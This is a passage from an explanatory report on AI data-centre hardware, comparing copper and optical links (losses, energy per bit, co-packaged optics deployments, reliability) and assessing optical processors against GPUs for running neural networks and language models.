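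This works for flash because every layer is the same, whereas a processor's layers contain different circuits and each transistor needs its own connections. A processor built this way would also be extremely slow. The cells along a flash hole share a single thin channel of lower-quality silicon, which carries little current, so reading data takes tens of microseconds, hundreds of times longer than with DRAM.

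Flash also stays cool because a chip reads or writes only a tiny fraction of its cells at a time, and the cells keep their data without power. A processor switches a far larger share of its transistors, billions of times a second. Memory manufacturers are trying to adapt flash's stacking method to DRAM, which could put far more memory above a processor but wouldn't add layers of logic.

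## Where does light already do better than wires?

Stacking shortens the connections inside one package, but the chips that run a large AI model also exchange data between packages, racks and halls. Data centres already use light for most of the longer links and copper for the shortest.

### Why electrical signals fade

Alternating current concentrates near the surface of a conductor, and more so at higher frequencies. At 50 GHz, roughly the top frequency in a modern 200 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) signal, nearly all the current in a copper wire flows in a skin about 0.3 micrometres deep. The rest of the metal carries little current, so the resistance is high. The insulation also absorbs more energy as the frequency rises. Each centimetre of wire removes the same fraction of the remaining signal, so the signal shrinks exponentially with distance.

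Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the power, and 10 dB leaves a tenth. In a conventional network switch, the path from the chip to the optical module on the front panel loses up to 22 dB at 200 Gb/s, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*. At that loss, less than 1% of the power arrives, and signal processors have to use energy to recover the data. An unpowered copper cable reaches about 1 metre at 224 Gb/s. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, expect this reach to fall to tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s.

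Infrared light in a fibre oscillates about 230 trillion times a second. Modulating it 100 billion times a second barely changes its frequency, so a higher data rate doesn't increase the loss in the glass. Kohli and Teissier (2026) report in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* that this loss is below 0.3 dB per kilometre, which means at least 93% of the light survives a kilometre. Different wavelengths can also share a fibre with little interference. Lightmatter, the start-up where Bernadskiy and colleagues work, puts up to 16 wavelengths in one fibre, for a total of 1.8 terabits per second (Tb/s).

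### One bit's journey

Inside a processor, data travels on hundreds of fairly slow wires, at about 4 Gb/s each. A circuit called a SerDes merges them into a few fast channels. An optical link then carries each bit through several steps:

- A laser, usually outside the package, supplies a steady beam.
- A modulator turns the bit into a change in brightness. NVIDIA's is a tiny silicon ring that traps light of one wavelength, and a voltage shifts that wavelength so that more or less light gets past.
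- A fibre carries the light to the other chip.
- A detector converts the light into a weak current, and an amplifier turns this into a voltage that ordinary circuits can read.

About 99% of the laser light never reaches the detector. The estimates in Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Will Dominate Scale-Up* give the following for a 100-milliwatt beam, using the lower end of the range for the modulator:

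| Stage | Loss | Light left |
|---|---|---|
| Connector into the first package | 1.5 dB | 71 mW |
| Modulator and the rest of the transmitter | 8.2 dB | 11 mW |
| Connector out of the package | 1.5 dB | 7.6 mW |
| Fibre and connectors between the two machines | 2.5 dB | 4.3 mW |
| Connector into the second package | 1.5 dB | 3.0 mW |
| Receiver, up to the detector | 4.0 dB | 1.2 mW |

The total loss, 19 dB, is nearly as high as that of the electrical path inside the conventional switch, but almost none of it comes from distance. Even 500 metres of fibre would account for only about 0.15 dB.

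The lasers also use a smaller share of the electricity than this waste suggests. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a 51.2 Tb/s Broadcom switch whose lasers draw 118 watts, while the modulators, detectors and their electronics draw 241 watts. That comes to 2.3 and 4.7 picojoules per bit (pJ/bit). They assume another 5 pJ/bit for the SerDes, the circuits that handle electrical signalling before and after the light, which makes this the largest share. Ring modulators also need small heaters that run constantly to keep them at the right wavelength, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Is Extending The Limits Of What's Possible In AI Data Centers*.

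### Copper, modules and co-packaged optics

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules, roughly finger-sized metal cartridges that technicians push into the front of a switch. Each module contains lasers, modulators and detectors, and usually a signal processor to clean up the electrical signal. "Linear" modules leave out the processor and rely on the one in the switch or GPU.

Co-packaged optics moves the converters into the same package as the chip, so the electrical signal travels millimetres instead of many centimetres. NVIDIA says this cuts the electrical loss from 22 dB to about 4 dB.

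Published energy figures differ a good deal:

| Type of link | pJ/bit (Kohli and Teissier) | pJ/bit (Bernadskiy and colleagues) | Reach | Tb/s per mm of chip edge, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpowered copper cable | 5 | About 5 | 1 m | 0.6–0.9 |
| Pluggable module | 13.5 | 21 | Hundreds of metres | 0.6–0.9 |
| Linear pluggable module | 10 | 13 | Hundreds of metres | 0.6–0.9 |
| Co-packaged optics (NVIDIA, Broadcom) | 8 | 12 | Kilometres | About 1 |
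| Optics joined more closely to the processor | Under 5 (Ayar Labs) | 4.3 (Lightmatter) | Kilometres | 0.9–3.6 (Lightmatter) |

Lightmatter has a stake because it sells a rival to conventional co-packaged optics, and Kohli and Teissier favour another kind of laser. Both sources still rank the options in the same order, and both find that copper uses less energy than today's co-packaged switches over any distance it can reach.

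In Bernadskiy and colleagues' design, a block of eight 224 Gb/s electrical channels takes up 3 millimetres of the chip's edge, which works out to 0.6 Tb/s per millimetre. Partly stacking the blocks raises this to 0.9 Tb/s per millimetre. Conventional co-packaged optics barely improves on that, because the data still leaves the chip through the same kind of electrical channel.

Lightmatter's Passage puts the optical layer underneath the processor, so data can leave from anywhere on the chip's face and travel less than 0.1 millimetres before it becomes light. The fibres still have to attach along an edge, at about four per millimetre, two for each direction. With 8 wavelengths of 56 Gb/s in each fibre, this gives 0.9 Tb/s per millimetre in each direction. With 16 wavelengths of 112 Gb/s, it gives 3.6 Tb/s.

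### What was in use by late 2026

Pluggable modules were still the default at the start of the year because they are relatively cheap, familiar and interchangeable between suppliers, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). In July, Broadcom was making limited shipments of its co-packaged 51.2 Tb/s Bailly switch, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. NVIDIA's co-packaged Spectrum-X photonic switch reached full production in August, with CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle as its first customers, 世界新聞網's *Nvidia乙太網路交換器量產 開啟AI矽光時代* reports.

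In November, the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec through NVIDIA's co-packaged switches. The two companies call it the first large deployment running production AI work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*).

Since 2020, Google has connected blocks of its TPU chips through optical circuit switches, in which tiny movable mirrors steer each beam of light from one fibre to another. An ordinary switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data, and converts the data back into light. Optical circuit switches skip the conversion, so they use very little power and don't need replacing when data rates rise. But their mirrors take milliseconds to move, and they can't sort individual packets. These limits matter little in AI training, where the same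 chips exchange data for hours. The switches also let Google route around a broken block. Kohli and Teissier report that Google and Huawei each plan groups of more than 9,000 closely linked chips.

Optical links attached directly to AI processors are less advanced. Ayar Labs (2026) won an award in November for demonstrating two accelerators, each with eight optical converters and more than 100 Tb/s of bandwidth. Celestial AI, which the chipmaker Marvell agreed in December 2025 to buy, designed an optical network to connect processors to large pools of shared memory. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) models that design and assumes that its converters use 5 pJ/bit.

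### How much energy can a whole cluster save?

Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs has three levels of switches, as Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. Data going between distant GPUs in such a network passes through five switches and so crosses six links. With pluggable modules at 13.5 pJ/bit, the trip takes 81 pJ/bit, or about 1,300 pJ for a 16-bit number, not counting the switch chips. An H100 could do almost 1,900 FLOPs with that energy. Co-packaged optics at 8 pJ/bit would cut the energy to the equivalent of about 1,100 FLOPs.

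GPUs do a lot of arithmetic for every number they send that far, so the network accounts for a modest share of the total, about 8% in Meta's cluster according to Ardestani and colleagues. NVIDIA's estimate for optical links is similar, at 10% of the power used for computing, or 40 megawatts for 100,000 servers (Shainer, 2025, *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*).

Co-packaged switches save only part of this. NVIDIA gives 30 watts for a conventional optical interface and 9 for a co-packaged one. A switch with 144 ports would therefore save about 3 kilowatts, which matches the specifications in Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, where the whole switch goes from 7.0 kilowatts to 3.95. The optics use 70% less power, but the switch as a whole uses only 44% less, because its chip still has to do the switching. Lambda calculates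 the savings for clusters of different sizes, with GPUs of 1,400 watts each:

| GPUs | Switches | Power saved | Share of the GPUs' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 12 | 37 kW | 4.6% |
| 4,608 | 100 | 305 kW | 4.7% |
| 10,368 | 216 | 658 kW | 4.5% |
| 41,472 | 1,440 | 4,392 kW | 7.6% |

The share jumps in the last row because two layers of 144-port switches can connect at most 144 × 144 / 2 = 10,368 GPUs. A larger cluster needs a third layer, so it has more switches per GPU.

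A data centre also powers processors, storage and cooling. Meta's site has 150 megawatts of power for GPUs rated at about 100 megawatts in total. At that ratio, Lambda's savings come to 3 to 5% of the site's power. Chips that become 40% more efficient each year gain that much in one or two months. Even a network that used no power would free 8 to 10% of the site's power, as much as those chips gain in three to four months.

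These figures leave out the short copper links inside each rack, which carry most of the data. At 5 pJ/bit, these links use 72 watts per GPU to carry 14.4 Tb/s. Co-packaged optics at 8 pJ/bit would use 115 watts, and optical modules at 20 pJ/bit would use 288. NVIDIA calculated that optical modules would have needed 20 of the 120 kilowatts budgeted for its 72-GPU rack, so it used over 5,000 copper cables. Optics would save energy there only below 5 pJ/bit, which Ayar Labs and Lightmatter say they can achieve.

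### Is light faster?

Replacing a good copper cable with optical fibre of the same length doesn't make a signal arrive sooner. Light in glass moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre. An electrical signal in a good copper cable takes between 4 and 5, because it travels as an electromagnetic wave through the insulation and doesn't have to wait for electrons to drift along the wire. Fibre can even add delay, because the signal has to be converted to light and back.

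Lambda measured 3.8% lower latency within a rack and 10.1% lower latency across a larger group of racks with its new switches than with pluggable modules, at the same throughput. Both versions used light, so the speed of light can't explain the difference. Lambda attributes it to the new switches' co-packaged optics, which don't need the modules' signal processors. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's account gives no dates or duration for the tests.

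Erdil's rule for token generation implies that cutting all delay between chips by 10% would shorten the time per token by about 7%. The real gain would be smaller, because most exchanges between chips travel over the copper links inside a rack.

### Why larger groups still help

Optics can speed up AI by letting more chips share very fast links. Bernadskiy and colleagues report that GPUs in the same group exchange data in 100 to 250 nanoseconds, at more than 12.8 Tb/s each. Between groups, the exchange takes 2 to 10 microseconds, at about 1.6 Tb/s. Copper's short reach limits a group to one or two racks.

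This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, where each token has to go to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to come back. If all the experts fit inside one group, this traffic never touches the slower network. Bernadskiy and colleagues modelled the training of a model with 4.7 trillion weights on 32,768 GPUs. They compared electrical groups of 144 GPUs, with 14.4 Tb/s each, with optical groups of 512 GPUs and 32 Tb/s each:

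| Experts used per token | Speed-up from optical groups | Speed-up if both groups had 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 8 of 256 | 2.7× | 1.3× |

With many small experts, the larger group therefore contributes about a factor of two, and the extra bandwidth contributes the rest. These figures come from Lightmatter's model of its own product, and nobody has tested the model on real hardware of that size. But Huawei has made a similar choice, connecting 384 processors through pluggable modules even though they use more power.

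Larger groups can also speed up text generation, since more chips can share the work of reading the weights. But the distance between chips then adds a significant delay. Light takes 150 nanoseconds to travel each way through 30 metres of fibre, about as long as a whole exchange within one of today's groups.

### Lasers, repairs and cost

Lasers fail more often than copper connections, especially when hot. By Lambda's count, 128,000 GPUs need about 655,000 pluggable modules on their switches. A fault in one link can interrupt a training job on thousands of GPUs and force it to restart from its last saved state.

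Co-packaged optics reduces the number of parts that can fail. NVIDIA's design needs two lasers instead of eight for every 1.6 Tb/s, and keeps them in removable units on the front of the switch. Lambda found that the optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggable modules. Kohli and Teissier report that in Meta's tests, links with co-packaged optics lasted about five times as long between failures.

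The remaining failures are harder to repair. A technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, but a fault in a co-packaged converter may mean replacing the whole package or board, as Yi and Wilkerson (2026) point out in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*. Broadcom's tests showed fewer than 66 unrepairable failures per billion hours for each 0.8 Tb/s converter. If the converters in NVIDIA's switches failed at that upper limit, one switch would have such a failure about every 12 years, and Lambda's 1,440-switch cluster would have one about every three days. The risk would be more serious on a GPU, which costs far more than a converter.

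Kohli and Teissier propose using many slower lasers that switch on and off without separate modulators. They estimate that adding 10% more lasers as spares would cut the failure rate of a 512-channel link from about 100 failures per billion hours to 10. The design would also allow simpler electronics, and they expect it to use about 0.75 pJ/bit in total. No such link is in large-scale use.

Manufacturing may hold back adoption longer than physics does. 聯合新聞網's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現* lists three bottlenecks: the yield of the optical converters, the supply of silicon photonics, and advanced packaging, for which the switches compete with AI chips. Workers also have to align each laser with its silicon light channel to within about 50 nanometres, largely by hand. Paul Marchal, whose company Photon Bridge is trying to automate this step, told LINK in *Fotonisch lego moet AI-datacenters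 van laserlicht voorzien* that production has to grow from tens of thousands of units to ten million by 2029.

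## Can light do the calculating itself?

Optical links carry data, while transistors at either end do the arithmetic. An optical processor also uses light for part of the arithmetic, usually to multiply a vector (a list of N numbers) by a matrix (an N × N table of numbers). This takes N² multiplications, because each of the N results is a sum of N products. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix-vector multiplication, with the data in the vector and the model's weights in the matrix.

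The better argument for optical computing is that light can perform a huge number of multiplications at once while losing very little energy. The usual argument is that light is fast, which McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, calls misleading. As with fibre and copper cables, the difference in speed is small, since light in a silicon chip is only about twice as fast as signals in the chip's wires.

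### Three ways to multiply with light

An interferometer on a chip splits a beam in two, delays one half by a fraction of a wavelength and recombines them. If the waves arrive in step, all the light leaves through one exit. If they arrive exactly out of step, it leaves through the other, and delays in between divide it in any chosen proportion. When two beams of amplitudes a and b come in, the beams going out are

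a × cos θ − b × sin θ  and  a × sin θ + b × cos θ

where the delay sets the angle θ. This is a multiplication by a 2 × 2 matrix. Two meshes of interferometers with a row of dimmers between them can multiply by any N × N matrix, using about N² parts. The light has to pass through about 2N interferometers in a row, however. If each lost 0.1 dB, or 2% of the light, 5% would survive a system with N = 64 and practically nothing would survive one with N = 1,000.

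Arrays of modulators avoid this problem. The brightness of each incoming beam represents one number in the vector. The chip splits the beam into copies and sends each copy through a modulator, which lets through a fraction equal to one weight. A detector then collects all the light for one result. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 and weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the detector receives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Brightness can't be negative, so designers represent a negative weight as the difference between two modulators. Each copy passes through only one modulator, but splitting a beam N ways leaves each copy with at most 1/N of the light.

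Free-space machines do the same thing with lenses. A row of tiny lamps shines on a panel similar to a liquid-crystal display, where the brightness of each pixel represents a weight. The lenses spread the light from each lamp along one row of pixels and gather the light from each column onto a detector. Beams can cross in three dimensions without disturbing each other, so a panel with 10 million pixels can do 10 million multiplications at once.

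### N² multiplications for 2N conversions

The numbers normally start and end in electronic memory. For each vector, the machine has to turn N numbers into light and N results back into bits. If each conversion takes 1 picojoule (pJ), the energy per multiplication is

2N × 1 pJ / N² = 2/N pJ

That comes to 31 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule) per multiplication at N = 64 and 2 fJ at N = 1,000. A digital chip, by contrast, uses about the same energy per multiplication whatever the matrix size. The interference itself is ideally reversible, so McMahon notes that an optical multiplier could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit for a digital one.

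Real conversions take more than 1 pJ. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, collected figures for fast components. Turning a 5-bit number into a voltage takes 10 pJ, amplifying a detector's signal takes 2.4 pJ, and turning the result into a 7-bit number takes 3.2 pJ. Reading an 8-bit number from memory on the chip, or writing one, takes another 2.4 pJ. Together, one input and one output cost about 20 pJ, ten times the simple estimate:

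| Width of the matrix (N) | Energy per multiplication at 1 pJ per conversion | With Anderson and colleagues' components |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31 fJ | 320 fJ |
| 128 | 16 fJ | 160 fJ |
| 1,000 | 2 fJ | 20 fJ |
| 10,000 | 0.2 fJ | 2 fJ |

Anderson and colleagues assume that NVIDIA's A100 uses 300 fJ for a multiplication and the addition that follows it. By these figures, an optical processor with N = 64 would use about as much energy as the A100, while one with N = 10,000 would use about 150 times less. McMahon, a co-author of that study, thinks optical processors will probably need an N above 10,000 to have any advantage. The table is more favourable partly because it leaves out the energy needed for the weights.

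Anderson and colleagues built a test bench from a 2016 phone screen, a liquid-crystal panel and a camera to find out whether a language model would tolerate optical errors. They ran about 10,000 sums of products from a real model on it, one at a time, then simulated whole models with the measured errors. The simulated models worked nearly as well as digital ones. In a separate test, 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs were precise enough.

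From this, Anderson and colleagues estimated that a full-size optical machine could run a model with 530 billion weights on about 1/140 of the energy an A100 would use. For a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights, the advantage would be about 8,500-fold. Nobody has built such a machine, and GPUs keep improving. The same researchers estimated that digital efficiency improves tenfold every seven years. At that rate, if an optical machine took ten years to develop, its 140-fold advantage would shrink to about 5-fold unless its converters and memory also improved. They likely would, since both kinds of machine use them.

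### Loading and holding the weights

Both columns of the table assume that the weights are already in place. Setting a modulator takes a conversion too, and a matrix has N² weights. If the machine uses each set of weights for b vectors before replacing it, the energy per multiplication becomes

2/N + 1/b pJ

At N = 1,000, this is 3 fJ if b is 1,000. If b is 1, it rises to 1,002 fJ and optics loses its advantage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* similarly reports that optics saves energy mainly with large models and large batches.

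A language model generating text for one user uses each weight only once per token. An optical processor that reloaded its weights for every token would therefore save no energy on arithmetic, and it would still have to read the weights from DRAM, which takes about 40 pJ for each 8-bit weight.

The alternative is to keep the whole model in the optics. A model with 70 billion weights would fill 7,000 panels of 10 million pixels each. Anderson and colleagues assume that a panel needs 2 watts to hold its pattern, so the model would draw 14 kilowatts even when idle. At 300 fJ per multiplication, a GPU's arithmetic for one token of this model takes 0.021 joules. Holding the optical weights would take more energy per token than that unless the machine produced at least 670,000 tokens a second, enough for over 2,000 users at 300 tokens a second each.

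Phase-change materials can hold a weight without power. They switch between two solid structures that transmit light differently, and stay in one until the next switch. But Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that these materials switch slowly and wear out. That might be acceptable for a model that stays in use for months.

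Language models also do some multiplications without fixed weights. In attention, the step that relates each token to the others, the model multiplies two sets of numbers it has just calculated. Anderson and colleagues find that attention would use a lot of an optical machine's energy for very little computation. *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026) describes a design called Lightening-Transformer that can change both sets of numbers within picoseconds and has less than a twelfth of the latency of earlier optical designs. Its electronics still have to supply both sets, so converting a number is worthwhile only if it is used in many multiplications.

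Training is harder still, because the weights change after every step and the calculations usually need more precision than running a finished model does.

### How much light does precision need?

The number of photons a detector counts varies randomly, like the number of particles in Cannell's estimate for a synapse. An 8-bit result therefore takes about 65,000 photons, which carry about 8 fJ at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres.

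That energy is used once per result, and each result is a sum of N products. At N = 1,000, it adds less than 0.01 fJ per multiplication. In Anderson and colleagues' simulations, the number of photons needed per multiplication did fall almost in inverse proportion to the model's width.

But each extra bit of precision quadruples the light needed, so a 16-bit result would take over 4 billion photons, or 550 pJ. At N = 1,000, that is 0.55 pJ per multiplication, compared with the roughly 1.4 pJ an H100 uses in total for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Reading the result also takes more energy, because the converter's energy use doubles with each bit. The converter that takes 3.2 pJ at 7 bits would need about 25 pJ at 10 bits.

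Other errors usually limit precision before photon noise does. Temperature changes shift the wavelengths that optical parts respond to, light leaks between neighbouring channels, and manufacturing leaves small differences between parts. McMahon writes that analog computers of any kind have trouble exceeding 10 bits of precision.

### Large parts and no memory

Optical parts can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light. Modulators and interferometers are typically at least tens of micrometres long, while transistors measure tens of nanometres. By McMahon's figures, a flat optical chip can hold about a million parts per square centimetre, compared with about 10 billion transistors for an electronic chip. The practical gap is smaller, because heat keeps an electronic chip from switching more than a few percent of its transistors in any one cycle.

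Physics World reports that each core of Lightmatter's optical processor measures 14 by 25 millimetres and multiplies by a matrix of 128 × 128 weights. That is 0.021 square millimetres per weight, including the analog circuits that control it. The memory cells for an 8-bit weight in SRAM take up about 0.17 square *micrometres*, roughly 125,000 times less. At the density of Lightmatter's cores, a model with 70 billion weights would cover 1,500 square metres of chip.

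Three-dimensional optics could relieve this problem. Light can travel through centimetres of glass or air without heating it, and McMahon calculates that a 5-centimetre cube has room for about 10¹⁵ separately addressable spots, 100,000 times as many as a flat device with the same sides. But nobody knows how to manufacture and program such a dense optical processor.

Storing intermediate results is also difficult, because a pulse of light has to keep moving. Delaying it by one microsecond takes about 200 metres of fibre. Optical machines therefore send most intermediate results back to electronic memory, which requires two more conversions each time. Anderson and colleagues think an easy way to store and reread data as light would remove many of the limits on optical processors.

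### Why optics still needs electronics

Light beams normally pass straight through each other. This is useful for doing many multiplications side by side, but it makes logic difficult, because in logic one signal has to control another. In 2010 the physicist David Miller set out what an optical transistor would need before anyone could build a general-purpose computer from it:

- One device's output must be able to drive the next device, and at least two of them.
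- Each device must restore a weakened or distorted signal to a clean 0 or 1.
- Light reflected from the output must not disturb the input.
- The device must work without extremely fine adjustment.
- The difference between 0 and 1 must not depend on how much light the signal has lost on the way.

Electronic transistors do all of this easily. McMahon thinks general-purpose optical processors are out of reach but sees more promise in specialised analog ones, which can tolerate some error.

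Even a specialised processor needs some way for signals to affect each other. Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* explains that these steps let a network learn more complex patterns. Without them, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because multiplying by a series of matrices is the same as multiplying once by their product.

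Some crystals respond nonlinearly to light, but only weakly. A simpler way to get a nonlinear response is to detect the light and use the resulting current to control a fresh beam. *Nonlinear optoelectronic engine drives monolithic integrated photonic computing* (Zhu and Zhu, 2025) describes a compact device that does this by connecting a detector to a ring-shaped modulator on the same chip. The device passes the signal on to the next stage, so it could replace some of the conversions to digital form and back.

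Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, write that developers can either make large optical multipliers and leave the other steps to electronics, or try to build deep networks that stay optical from end to end. The companies with the largest machines have chosen the first approach.

### Lightmatter's processor and the H100

Lightmatter, the maker of the Passage optical links, presented its processor in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor combines four of the 128 × 128 cores with electronic control chips and contains about a million optical components and 50 billion transistors. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that learned to play Atari games, all without retraining for the optical hardware. According to Liu and colleagues, ResNet was 97.8%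 as accurate on the processor as on a 32-bit digital computer when classifying a standard set of small photographs.

Two techniques made this precision possible. Each block of numbers shares a scale factor, so the optics only have to handle short whole numbers. The chip also amplifies each analog result before converting it to bits. This preserves small differences that the converter would otherwise round away, though the largest values may exceed the converter's range.

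Lightmatter's processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule. An H100 does 1.4 trillion per joule at 16 bits, which makes it about 1.7 times as efficient. The H100's arithmetic is also more demanding, because each of its 16-bit numbers has its own exponent, while whole blocks of numbers share one in the format Lightmatter calls 16-bit.

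The comparison also depends on how Lightmatter counts operations. NVIDIA counts a multiplication and its addition as two operations, but Lightmatter may count them as one. Its four cores hold 65,536 weights, and using each weight a billion times a second would then give 65.5 trillion operations a second. If so, its figure by NVIDIA's method would be 1.6 trillion operations per joule, slightly above the H100's. Either way, the two chips' efficiencies are within a factor of two of each other.

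The simple formula gives only 16 fJ per multiplication for a matrix with N = 128. Lightmatter's processor uses 1.2 to 2.4 pJ, or 75 to 150 times as much, partly because dedicated circuits have to keep each of the million optical elements stable. The light uses a small part of the total energy, but its 3 to 6 pJ per result is still several hundred times the minimum for 8-bit precision.

The control chips use an old 12-nanometre process, so a newer version could be considerably more efficient. But Lightmatter writes that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and that moving data would still take energy even if arithmetic used almost none.

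### Other optical machines

*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor from Lightelligence. The paper appeared in *Nature* at the same time as Lightmatter's. The processor has over 16,000 optical components, multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix up to a billion times a second and delivers each result in as little as 3 nanoseconds. Its precision is about 7.6 bits.

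Lightelligence tested the processor on Ising problems, which involve setting many two-way switches so that as few pairs as possible conflict. The processor repeatedly multiplies the current settings by the same matrix, so the weights stay in place, and uses the result to choose the next settings. A little noise even helps the search escape from poor solutions. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, report that the processor solved such problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs.

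That result makes optics look good, but it may be due as much to the weakness of GPUs on tiny tasks as to the strength of optics. An H100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, mostly because of overhead. A digital chip with 4,096 multipliers and the same matrix built in could probably also finish in a few nanoseconds, since it would need only a few clock cycles.

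*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a free-space machine that Microsoft built from 16 tiny lamps, two liquid-crystal panels and 16 detectors. The machine avoids converting values to digital form at every step by running in a loop. Light does the multiplication, analog circuits apply the nonlinear function, and the result goes straight back to the lamps. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine repeats the loop until the values settle, and only then converts them to bits. Noise does less harm than usual because each pass pulls the values back towards the same answer.

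The machine recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, reconstructed medical images and found ways to settle financial transactions. It holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models one after another. But most of the weights in the smaller image classifier are in the digital layer that prepares each picture, which has 12,544. The answer settles in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled it over 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

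Kalinin and colleagues project that a future version would do 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times as many as leading GPUs. The existing machine does 512 operations every 20 nanoseconds, or 26 billion a second, about 1/40,000 of an H100's throughput.

Two smaller chips followed in 2026. One of them, *LightIN*, published in March, is a mesh of interferometers that can multiply by a 4 × 4 matrix at about 6-bit precision. It recognises a simple image in 260 picoseconds and uses 1.9 pJ per multiplication, somewhat more than an H100 uses at 16 bits.

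*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, April 2026) describes the newer chip. It has nine inputs and three outputs, fits with its electronics into a standard server rack and runs ordinary AI software. Its results are off by 19% on average in a single pass, and by 11% when four passes are averaged. With averaging, it classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly but only 72% of small colour photographs. Running just the last layer of the photograph classifier digitally raised its accuracy by 6%.

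Meyer and colleagues, who are unusually open about energy, project that their system would use 2.5 watts in continuous operation, mostly for converters and amplifiers, and perform 0.022 trillion operations per joule. NVIDIA's H200 reaches 5.65 trillion operations per joule at 8 bits if it can skip multiplications by zero, and half that if it can't. If the optical system's power grew only with the number of inputs and outputs, a matrix of roughly 600 × 600 would match the lower H200 figure. Replacing all 27 weights currently takes 62 milliseconds, long enough for 62 million vectors to pass through the chip.

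| Machine | Matrix | Precision | Speed | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 16 bits with shared exponents | 65.5 trillion operations a second | 0.8 trillion |
| Lightelligence | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits | 3 ns per result | — |
| Microsoft | 16 × 16 | 9 bits for weights | 20 ns per loop | 500 trillion (projected) |
| *LightIN* | 4 × 4 | 6.2 bits | 260 ps per image | 1.1 trillion |
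| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | 11–19% error | 1 ns per vector | 0.022 trillion |

The German company Q.ANT has come closer to ordinary use by installing its second-generation optical processors at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. Live in the Future reports that, compared with the first generation, they multiply matrices at 50 times the rate, run ResNet 25 times faster and use a sixth of the energy per task. These figures don't show how the processors compare with a GPU.

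### Could light shorten a train of thought?

Most of the case for optics concerns throughput and energy, but Lightelligence's time of 3 nanoseconds per multiplication also matters for serial speed. A 100-layer model needs 400 dependent multiplications for each token, which would take 1.2 microseconds at that speed. The fastest services of 2026 need about 230 microseconds for a whole token.

A large model's matrices, however, are around 10,000 numbers wide rather than 64. At the density of Lightmatter's cores, one such matrix would cover about 2 square metres. Light would take roughly 12 nanoseconds to cross 1.5 metres of silicon, and the conversions would add a few more. Even so, all 400 multiplications would take less than 10 microseconds. The light would also add up the products across the whole matrix, so chips would no longer need to exchange partial results.

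So an optical machine of this size could in principle run one model considerably faster. But besides doing the multiplications, it would still have to read the stored data about earlier tokens, calculate attention, apply the nonlinear functions and pass each layer's result to the next. If those other steps took 50 microseconds per token, the model would write at most 20,000 tokens a second, even if the multiplications took no time.

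### What would show that optics is better?

Optical processors suit work that uses the same large matrix many times, needs 8 bits or fewer and produces few results for each calculation. McMahon expects the first clear advantage where the input is already light. A camera could pass its image through an optical network before converting it to electrical signals, and send on only a short summary. Signals in optical fibres are another candidate, since they start and end as light. Ising problems are also suitable, because every round uses the same matrix.

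Language models suit optical hardware less well. Their matrices are wide enough and they tolerate low precision, but they have far more weights than any optical machine can hold, and long texts require a lot of attention computation. None of the machines above has generated text with a large language model. Lightmatter ran BERT, but that model dates from 2018 and has a few hundred million weights at most. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) notes that most optical demonstrations are small image classifiers, and that only a few papers even analyse large language models.

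In a convincing test, an optical machine would run a complete open model, for example one with 70 billion weights, and give answers as good as those from a GPU. The test would count all the electricity used, including by the lasers, converters, memory and temperature control. The machine should be compared with the best electronic system of the same year, serving the same number of users with texts of the same length. Tokens per joule and tokens per second for one user should be reported separately, because an optical machine could be better on one measure and worse on the other.

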